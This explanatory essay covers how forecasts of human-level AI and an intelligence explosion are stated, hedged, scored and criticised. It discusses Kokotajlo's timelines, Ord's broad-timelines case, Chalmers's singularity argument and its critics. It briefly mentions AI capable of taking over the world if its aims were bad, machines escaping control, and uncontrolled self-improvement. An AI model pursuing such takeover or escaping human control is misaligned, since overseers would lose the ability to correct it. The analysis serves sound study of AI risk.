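# How forecasts of human-level AI and an intelligence explosion are stated, hedged and received

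## What a forecast of human-level AI says

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that matches people across nearly all kinds of intellectual work. Many researchers now use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for roughly the same thing. Researchers have been trying to predict when it will arrive since the 1960s. A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level. Governments, companies and funders use timelines to decide how urgently to prepare. Published estimates for broadly similar systems have ranged from a couple of years to most of a century.

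Some forecasters also predict that human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI from about the human level to far beyond it. This would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems is better than the last at improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965.

A full forecast has four parts: an event, a spread of probability over the dates when it might happen, one or two numbers that summarise that spread, and the conditions under which the forecast holds. In conversation, people usually repeat only the summary numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the first three parts in unusual detail in January 2026. The conditions came later, which illustrates how easily people leave them out.

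### The event

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), a column on estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone, gives the invented example of a warning that the economy of Ruritania may soon face a currency crisis. The warning sounds authoritative, but it can't be proved wrong because nobody has defined "crisis" or "soon". The remedy proposed by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied expert prediction, was to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait.

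The forecast "human-level AI by 2030" gives a deadline but no way to measure human level. Kokotajlo forecasts a more narrowly defined event, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. One could in principle check this by choosing tasks and comparing the AI with top experts on each. But a reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that nobody had said how to measure "virtually". If a system beat the experts at nineteen tasks in twenty and failed badly at the rest, two honest judges could disagree about whether it was TED-AI.

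Some forecasters prefer a tighter test and ask when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, which is easier to count. But the answer depends heavily on the hardest few jobs, and people may keep doing some of those for legal or personal reasons long after AI has transformed everything else.

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord collects several forecasts that readers tend to group together under AGI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar role. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord's own median is 2038, for AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. These dates can't be compared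 as estimates of a single event, because an AI could pass Patel's test years before it passed Ord's, or the other way round. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median was 2047 under one definition of the event and 2116 under another.

Ord thinks the vague terms still have a use. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for the stretch inside the cloud, although once they are in the mist they will argue about where it began. That argument had started by February 2026, when *Nature* ran a piece contending that the best existing systems already counted as AGI. Ord would set the bar higher but thinks the matter is debatable. A loosely defined event can therefore happen without people agreeing that it has, which leaves no way to score the forecast.

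### The distribution and the numbers people quote from it

Someone unsure of a date can spread 100 percentage points of probability across all the dates that seem possible. This is a probability distribution. Write F(t) for the chance that the event has happened by date t. F starts near zero and climbs, and the usual summary numbers are readings taken from it:

- The modal year, or mode, is the single year in which F rises most: the likeliest year.
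- The median date is where F reaches 50%.
- The 80% interval runs from the date where F reaches 10% to the date where it reaches 90%.

In Ord's reading of Kokotajlo's distribution for the arrival of TED-AI, the most likely year is 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27%. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* puts the median at December 2030.

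Kokotajlo's most likely year, 2028, comes two years before his median because the distribution is lopsided. It rises quickly to a peak and then falls slowly over decades, so most of the probability lies after the peak. F reaches 10% at some point in 2027 and is about 27% at the end of 2028, so Kokotajlo gave TED-AI less than a one-in-five chance of arriving even in the most likely year.

Ord also cuts the distribution into American presidential terms, a unit that policymakers think in. The last column here adds up his figures.

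| Period | Chance of TED-AI arriving in it | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| The term after, to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Later | 24% | |

If January 2029 comes without TED-AI and Kokotajlo has learned nothing else in the meantime, the 28% he gave the current term is ruled out, and the remaining 72% has to be scaled up to 100%. The chance for the next term becomes 35/72, or about 49%, so the new median falls just after January 2033. His median would have moved more than two years later without any change of mind. Consistency requires some movement of this kind, though outsiders often suspect bad faith when a forecaster's date moves later.

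Confusing the mode with the median creates a similar false impression. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story of superhuman AI set in their modal year, but their medians were somewhat later. Their group, the AI Futures Project, later released a new model and complained that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old mode with a median-style date from the new model. Part of the "delay" the newspapers reported was therefore just the difference between the two statistics. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not given its old medians or its new mode much prominence.

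### What "a two-year timeline" could mean

*What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short note posted in April 2026, explains why most people who say "I have a two-year timeline" cannot be giving the mean of their forecast, though a newcomer may well assume they are. To calculate the mean, one multiplies each possible date by its probability and adds the results. But a careful forecaster leaves some chance that AGI never arrives, perhaps because of a catastrophe or a permanent ban, and "never" has no date to multiply. If one treats it as infinitely far off, the mean is infinite even when the chance is one in a thousand, and if one leaves it without a value, the mean is undefined.

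That leaves three possible meanings. The speaker may mean the average over only those futures in which AGI arrives, which statisticians call a conditional mean. The speaker may mean the median. That is the note's guess about common usage, because forecasting sites such as Metaculus, which pool many people's estimates, define their numbers that way. Or the speaker may mean the mode, as one reader said in reply, adding that using the mode makes timelines sound shorter.

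Kokotajlo's timeline in January 2026 was two years by the mode and nearly five by the median. A conditional mean is very sensitive to the far tail. Ten percentage points of probability placed fifty years away add five years to the mean. Moving those points to a hundred years away would not change the median.

The median works better when AGI might never arrive, but it can still mislead. If a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of never arriving, the cumulative probability F can't exceed 60%, and it reaches 50% only when AGI has arrived in five sixths of the futures that contain it. The median will then look very late even if AGI, should it come at all, would probably come soon. If the chance of "never" is above 50%, there is no median date. The note sensibly recommends stating which statistic is being used and mentioning the chance of "never" if it is more than negligible.

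### The case for broad timelines

Ord argues that most people who follow AI should hold a broad distribution over timelines, rather than sort themselves into short- and long-timeline camps as they often do. One reason he gives is that well-informed people have disagreed for years and still do. Anyone who holds a narrow range must think it very unlikely that some equally able colleague sees the matter more clearly. Many of those colleagues come from other fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no one person can fully judge.

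The other reason is that the experts' own distributions are broad. Kokotajlo is among the best-known advocates of short timelines, and his 80% interval is about 25 years wide. In 2023 he, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each drew a distribution for when AI would replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a great deal. Kokotajlo has since moved his distribution later, and Erdil has moved his earlier. Ord thinks it would be reasonable to blend the three by averaging the probabilities they give for each year. His own 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

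The second reason is stronger. Some of the public disagreement comes from people forecasting different events, as with the dates of 2032, 2038 and 2045, and it would shrink if they agreed on a definition. In the 2023 comparison, though, all three forecasters answered the same question, and their answers still covered a broad range. The argument from disagreement also depends on how far one should defer to peers, and a forecaster with unusually good evidence can reasonably defer less. Ord's case for a broad distribution rests on the premise that the evidence is too thin to pin down a date, so the distribution could reasonably narrow if more evidence accumulates.

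Ord also worries that a named year misleads listeners even when it is an accurate median. He expects almost everyone to understand "4 years" as somewhere between three and five. In his experience, most people treat the named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" rather than as a median. When the year passes, they dismiss the forecaster, and perhaps the forecaster's whole community, as discredited. He thinks a policymaker who understood Kokotajlo's curve would sum it up as "you have no idea when it will happen", with a range from next year to six presidential terms away. In Ord's view, that summary undersells the curve but is still better than "4 years". No experiment supports these observations about audiences, though the press's treatment of *AI 2027* fits them.

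Much of the disagreement between the camps may also come from people describing different parts of the same probability distribution. On Ord's distribution, a person alarmed about AI is correct to say that the world could be transformed within a few years, and a more cautious person is also correct to say that ten or twenty years is more likely than two or three.

Ord compares a minister who picks a convenient date from the credible range to plan around to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He argues that society at large should put more effort into the possibility that AI arrives early than its probability alone would suggest, because that is when people will be least prepared. Specialists in AI safety may make the opposite mistake and neglect work that takes years to produce results. A book, for example, needs about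 five years to have much effect. Ord gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

### Calibration, and why one event cannot settle it

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. A common way to score single forecasts is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

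Suppose one person gives TED-AI a 20% chance of arriving by some date, another gives it 90%, and the date passes without it. The first scores 0.2² = 0.04 and the second 0.9² = 0.81, where lower is better. If TED-AI had arrived, the scores would have been 0.64 and 0.01. A person who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Shading a forecast to sound cautious or dramatic makes the expected score worse. If someone believes the true chance is q and states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

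The 0.04 does not show that the first person is calibrated, because calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. The outcome is evidence in favour of the first person over the second, since the first forecast made it eight times as probable (80% against 10%), but an equally lucky guess of 1% would have scored even better. Distinguishing events that happen 20% of the time from events that happen 30% of the time takes roughly a hundred separate cases, and TED-AI will arrive at most once. Splitting its date into many yes-or-no questions (by 2027, by 2028, by 2029) doesn't help much, because a single arrival date settles all of them.

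People can score forecasts of smaller things that come due sooner. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments), AI researchers and company leaders had expected. Harford sees a similar advantage in a new project, involving Tetlock, that forecasts AI disasters causing a thousand or more deaths, because we can observe the smaller disasters and may learn something from them about the larger ones.

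How much a forecaster's record on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests, supports their forecast of human-level AI depends on how closely the two are linked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected high-level machine intelligence (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But a person can expect high scores and still have a long timeline because they think the tests measure little of what matters. A good record on benchmarks would not show that this person's timeline was right.

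### Conditions and other hedges

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that even the people who made Kokotajlo's January forecast were unclear whether it allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. Their supporting documents implied that they had adjusted for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. They settled on forecasts that apply only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

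A condition such as "if nobody slows development" changes the number. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date if nobody slows development and a 10% chance if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance. The unconditional forecast is then 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%. The forecaster can honestly report either 50% or 38%, but the 50% assumes no slowdown, so nobody can score it if one happens.

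Forecasts also need dates of issue, because forecasters can change their estimates substantially within months. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their median dates for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By 10 November, the six forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In January, Kokotajlo's figure for the same event and date had been somewhere between 10% and 27%.

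Forecasters hedge in several ways, and often combine them. A probability, such as 27% by 2028, is the easiest to score later. A range, such as 2027 to after 2050, shows how unsure the forecaster is, but only if readers also know how much of the probability lies inside it. A condition limits the forecast to futures in which the condition holds.

Verbal qualifiers are harder to interpret, and experiments have shown that different readers assign them different probabilities. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, tries to infer what probability the company attached to its prediction and finds that phrases such as "we expect"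 suggest more than 50%.

The last form is the model caveat, a warning that a calculation leaves things out. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's inputs rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Its forecasters therefore publish the model's output separately from an all-things-considered forecast, their final judgement after allowing for what the model may have missed. For the full automation of coding, Eli Lifland's version of the model gave a median of late 2030, but Lifland's own median was mid-2032, mainly because of possible errors in the model and shortages of training data. For TED-AI, by contrast, Lifland's final median in January 2026 was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model ignored ways AI might speed up chip design and the wider economy.

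## Good and Chalmers: the intelligence explosion as a conditional argument

I. J. Good worked out the idea of an intelligence explosion in talks in 1962 and 1963 and finished revising the paper in May 1964, according to his own note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" came out in 1965. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

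The first step of Good's argument is hard to fault because it follows from his definition. A machine that beats everyone at every intellectual activity also beats everyone at designing machines. But an explosion requires each new machine to design a better one for many generations, without the improvements dwindling away. The definition doesn't guarantee this, so Good's "unquestionably" was too strong.

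Good also gave a date, calling it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century" and that it would lead to an intelligence explosion (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*). The century ended without such a machine. "More probable than not" covers everything from 51%, which would give a Brier score of 0.26, to 99%, which would give 0.98. Good therefore did worse than someone who always answers 50% and scores 0.25, but his wording is too vague to tell by how much. He hedged the date but not the explosion, which went untested because nobody had built the machine that was supposed to start it.

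Later writers dropped some of Good's caution. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes that proviso, but the philosopher David Chalmers left it out when he quoted the sentence in *The Singularity* (2010). Chalmers also listed Good among people who had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, without mentioning that Good had called it "more probable than not".

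### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers's aim was to turn Good's reasoning into explicit premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, and he defines three levels of machine:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

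Chalmers argues that there will be AI before long; that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. He concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. He qualifies each premise and the conclusion with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban on research.

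Chalmers bases his claim that there will be AI mainly on brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine whose parts interact according to physical laws, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be AI. Some philosophers, including John Searle, hold that a system could copy all of our behaviour and still understand nothing. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. He argues that a system with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

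Chalmers also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who wonders how hard it is to produce will be living on such a planet. The fact that it evolved here may therefore be little evidence of the difficulty. Partly for this reason, Chalmers gave evolution a secondary role in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) and rested the premise on emulation.

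The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at reproducing does not make the children more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible, because people nearly always find ways to improve a program or a learning algorithm soon after it first works.

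Brain emulation, the main support for the first premise, is a poor example of an extendible method, because a more accurate emulation of an average brain is only a better copy of an average brain. Chalmers grants this, but replies that emulations running at high speed or in large numbers would help researchers find an extendible method. That is reasonable, but it adds an assumption that the argument needs if AI first comes through emulation. The definitions also leave a smaller gap. Chalmers defines AI as matching an average person and AI+ as surpassing the most intelligent, so the method has to keep yielding improvements from the average human level to beyond the highest.

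The step from AI+ to AI++ is the crucial one. AI₁ is the first AI+, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. Chalmers argues that each system AIₙ will create a successor, AIₙ₊₁, that is more intelligent by at least δ. Enough steps of at least that size will cover any finite distance, so the sequence eventually reaches AI++. To keep the steps from shrinking, Chalmers assumes what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

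The outcome depends heavily on this assumption. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough, since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. Chalmers also considers gains that shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said it would, but the product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … levels off at about 1.21, so the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

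Chalmers offers only brief evidence that the gains would hold up. He says that even among humans, small differences in design capacity seem to lead to large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

Chalmers makes the assumption easier to defend by weakening it. It only has to hold for some type of system that people can build, and only for enough generations to reach AI++. He also shows that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. If systems better at programming can create systems that are better at it still, programming ability would explode, and so would any ability that rises with it, such as scientific reasoning. Which abilities rise together is a separate question, and he accepts that it is open.

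The premises imply the conclusion but not its timing, since each step from AIₙ to AIₙ₊₁ could take a century. To conclude that AI++ will come "soon after" AI+, Chalmers adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than brains. Forty-nine generations in thirty years would require a new one about every seven months. Small doubts about each step also compound, so someone who is 80% confident of the first premise, and 80% confident of each later step given the one before, should be only about 51% confident of AI++.

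### Centuries, decades and defeaters

Chalmers lists several earlier forecasts besides Good's. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, Eliezer Yudkowsky at one time expected a singularity by 2021, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers instead defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. These definitions are conservative, as he says, but they also set a deadline too distant for today's readers to check. Counting from 2010, it would be 2210 at the earliest, and he doesn't say how many centuries he means.

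Chalmers's own credence that human-level AI would arrive before 2100 was "somewhere over one-half", and he would be surprised to see it within three decades (by 2040). He thought software was the main bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI, a much harder target than Chalmers's AI, was December 2030. If that proves even roughly right, Chalmers's timeline was too long, though his argument would be unaffected. Chalmers gave no credence for the later premises or for the chance of a defeater, so readers can't work out how likely he thought superintelligence was.

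Chalmers was more careful to separate possible obstacles that would show the argument was wrong from those that would only stop an intelligence explosion from happening.

| Kind of obstacle | Example | What it would mean for the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Gains shrink with each generation | A premise is false |
| Correlation | Programming ability soars but scientific ability does not | The explosion happens but matters less |
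| Situational defeater | A war or an energy shortage halts research | The argument stands |
| Motivational defeater | People ban the research, or AI+ systems choose not to build successors | The argument stands |

Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely, though he wasn't sure there would be any. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

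### Pigliucci, McDermott and the 2012 exchange

In 2009, before the paper appeared, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in New York and wrote a scathing post about the talk on his blog, Rationally Speaking. He complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++, and that he left critics to disprove his premises instead of giving positive reasons for them. When asked what a defeater was, Chalmers apparently said it was more or less anything, human or natural, that could obstruct the development of AI. Pigliucci concluded that the argument amounted to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)".

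One of the blog's readers linked to a recording of Chalmers's talk and said that Chalmers did define the terms. He does define them in the published paper, where he also argues for each premise and addresses the complaint about defeaters. He agrees that the conclusion would be nearly trivial if a defeater were anything that could prevent a singularity, so he restricts the word to things that stop systems from using a capacity they already have. Pigliucci's doubts about measurement are harder to answer, because nobody has a test that could show that a machine is as far above the smartest human as that person is above a mouse.

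In *Theorem (informal statement)* (2012), the computer scientist Drew McDermott claimed that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, so that some answers are easy to check but can take impossibly long to find. McDermott's formal version took one of the hardest families of problems in NP and required each improved program to be able to quickly solve every problem in it up to a certain size, which grew with each improvement.

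Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied in a 2012 chapter that an intelligence explosion doesn't require a machine to solve every hard instance of these problems. People can't do that either, and a machine could vastly outperform them while failing on many of the same instances. Muehlhauser reported that McDermott agreed with this rebuttal when shown it.

McDermott argued in his published commentary, *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012), that a series of improvements, each exponentially smaller than the last, will reach a limit. Chalmers answered that he had defined every step to be at least δ, so the steps could not shrink like that. He was right about the logic, but his answer leaves open whether steps of that size would keep coming. Chalmers also pointed out that extendible methods need only carry AI as far as AI+, so a small amount of extendibility is enough.

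McDermott's commentary was one of 26. By Chalmers's count, about four of the articles agreed that a singularity is likely, about eleven more were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were wholeheartedly sceptical. Only three of those seven engaged with his arguments in detail. In one of these, Selmer Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine in a more powerful computational class. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, which would leave plenty of room for greater intelligence within it.

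Chalmers relied largely on his hedges in replying to other critics. The cultural studies scholar Arkady Plotnitsky doubted that anyone could emulate something as complex as the brain. Chalmers replied that he had been counting on having centuries. He allowed until about the end of this century to simulate cells and their connections, another century for the rest of the brain's structure, and a third century for its body and surroundings, but he admitted that these were rough guesses. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that some catastrophe would probably come first. Chalmers was content to conclude that superintelligence would come unless a catastrophe prevented it.

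The economist Robin Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers needed a time limit to answer this objection. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, which over 300 years comes to 90 points, enough for AI+ at best. Predicting superintelligence "within centuries" is therefore a stronger claim than predicting it eventually, though nobody now alive will be able to check it.

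Chalmers was disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis. A teacher in his audience at Berkeley came closer with the "superteacher", a person who surpasses all existing teachers. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the pupils' brains eventually limit how much they can improve. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't make an intelligence explosion likely, and defenders of Good's argument have to show that designing AI differs from training teachers.

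### Whether the growth would last

The philosopher David Thorstad took up the neglected assumption in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies that anyone has shown it would then keep improving fast enough, for long enough, to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks the claim of such sustained growth is extraordinary and requires extraordinary evidence.

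Thorstad is doubtful mainly because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but they needed huge increases in labour and money to do it, because the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because the easiest discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

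He also expects bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process can go arbitrarily fast but the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Building better hardware means opening mines, constructing factories and generating power, all of which take time. Physical limits come next, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Thorstad's last reason is that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather prediction. The number of transistors in the best chips rose 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. But the chess comparison depends on the scale. Each extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in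 ratings is exponential growth in odds. Chalmers had warned that his own argument could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a rescaled version of it, and the same criticism applies to Thorstad's objection.

Thorstad's objection to the Turing example is strong. The example comes from the earliest days of computing, before researchers had used up the easy ideas, and a single case can't show that gains would continue over dozens of generations. Using it as evidence also confuses intelligence with the ability to design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

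Defenders reply that progress need not slow as ideas get harder to find. A reader of *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a digest of Thorstad's paper, pointed out that if AI systems' research output grows faster than the difficulty of the problems, progress accelerates even though each doubling is harder than the last. Chip doublings continued for decades while research productivity fell, which shows that this is possible for a time. The question is whether better AI would supply extra research effort quickly enough, which economists and AI researchers have since modeled with equations.

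The same reader suggested comparing amounts of intellectual labour instead of intelligence. Even if no single machine were vastly cleverer than a person, AI systems might together do orders of magnitude more intellectual work than humanity does. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) make a related argument in *Rebooting the singularity*. They separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. They also offer evidence that strong growth is plausible.

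A critic of their paper doubted that running more copies of an AI researcher is like hiring more people, because the copies would share the same blind spots. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies could retrain and work on different problems, and that a company hiring ever more humans has to settle for weaker candidates. Neither side had evidence about large groups of copies.

The disagreement partly depends on how fast the growth is assumed to be. Under hyperbolic growth, a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. In Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence*, intelligence approaches infinity after 18 months. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if hyperbolic growth continued. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites Thorstad in calling sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, and adds that friction and limits in natural systems typically bend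 such growth into an S-shaped curve.

Chalmers doesn't need hyperbolic growth. A hundredfold increase over thirty years requires doubling about every four and a half years, and an S-curve could allow that if it flattened out far enough above the human level. Thorstad considers sustained exponential growth a very strong assumption too, so Chalmers still needs better evidence than the Turing example. But his slower timetable avoids the least plausible version of the hypothesis. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, similarly concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change what AI can do, in ways that matter for safety, within a short time.

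### How "absent defeaters" could be tested

The phrase "absent defeaters" makes Chalmers's claim more honest by limiting it to what he could argue for. He had arguments about whether AI+ systems could design AI++, which is a question about intelligence and computing, but no special knowledge of whether war, law or people's motives would prevent it. His third premise would still be false if AI+ systems had ample resources and were trying to build better successors, but their gains faded out well short of AI++.

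In practice, though, the phrase makes the claim harder to refute. Nobody can run that test until AI+ exists, and the result might be ambiguous even then. If progress stalled for lack of chips or energy, Thorstad could say that the growth assumption had failed, and Chalmers could say that a situational defeater had intervened. Chalmers admits in a footnote that resource limits could count as either, and says that this won't matter much for his purposes. It matters a good deal for judging the claim, because much of Thorstad's case about bottlenecks and physical constraints concerns such limits.

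Chalmers could have closed most of this gap by deciding in advance which shortages would count against him and by giving a probability for the remaining defeaters. Without that probability, his wording is compatible with very different forecasts. Suppose AI++ has a 90% chance of arriving by 2150 if no defeater intervenes, and no chance if one does. If the chance of a defeater is 40%, the overall forecast is 0.6 × 90% = 54%. If the chance of a defeater is 95%, the overall forecast is 0.05 × 90% = 4.5%.

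## Muehlhauser and Salamon: ruling out confidence in both directions

Chalmers gave a credence for the arrival of human-level AI but none for the steps after it. In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon tried to work out how confident anyone could reasonably be about either. Both worked at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In their chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, written for an academic anthology, they make three claims:

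- There is a "substantial chance" that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
- If they do, there is a "good chance" that an intelligence explosion will lead to vastly superhuman AI.
- An uncontrolled explosion "could" destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

"Could" commits Muehlhauser and Salamon only to a possibility. "Substantial" and "good" describe probabilities without giving numbers, and the second applies only if people create human-level AI. The wording is compatible with a 15% chance that people create human-level AI this century and that it leads to an explosion, if "substantial" means 30% and "good" means 50%. It is also compatible with a 64% chance, if both mean 80%.

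Muehlhauser and Salamon's paper is a little more cautious about the explosion than an earlier extended abstract with the same title, by Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*. The abstract described the range of scenarios without a fairly rapid takeoff as "comparatively small, although non-negligible".

### What they chose not to claim

Muehlhauser and Salamon list several popular ideas about the singularity that they do not defend. They don't assume that chips will keep improving at their historical rate, that better hardware determines progress in software, that technological trends are exponential, that AI progress will accelerate, or that intelligent machines will be conscious. Refuting any of these ideas therefore doesn't refute their three claims. One newcomer who read a late draft thought the disclaimers made Muehlhauser and Salamon sound defensive, but the disclaimers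 show which objections are relevant.

They also refuse to tell a detailed story about the future, because a story can be improbable even when each step is probable. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a 35% chance of coming true. With twenty steps, the chance falls to 12%.

Muehlhauser and Salamon look for outcomes that many different paths could lead to, just as eyes evolved several times in different animals. If three routes to human-level AI each had a 20% chance of success and were independent, there would be a 49% chance that at least one succeeds. The true figure would be lower because the routes aren't independent. For example, a war or a long economic collapse could stop both brain emulation and ordinary AI programming.

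### The record of confident predictions

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". He gave no probability or conditions. If he meant it as a certainty, the forecast's Brier score was 1, the worst possible.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 dated predictions, going back to the 1950s, that researchers for the Singularity Institute had collected. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint when someone had given a range. Experts' dates were often fifty years apart, and 15 of the predictions had already failed.

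Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular theories about AI forecasters. One is that they expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The data didn't support this, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The other is that they always predict AI is about twenty years away. The data supported this slightly more, since 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead.

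They had reasons to expect poor results. Experts tend to do well at tasks they repeat often and get quick feedback on. Someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years gets no such feedback for two decades, which is too late to help them improve.

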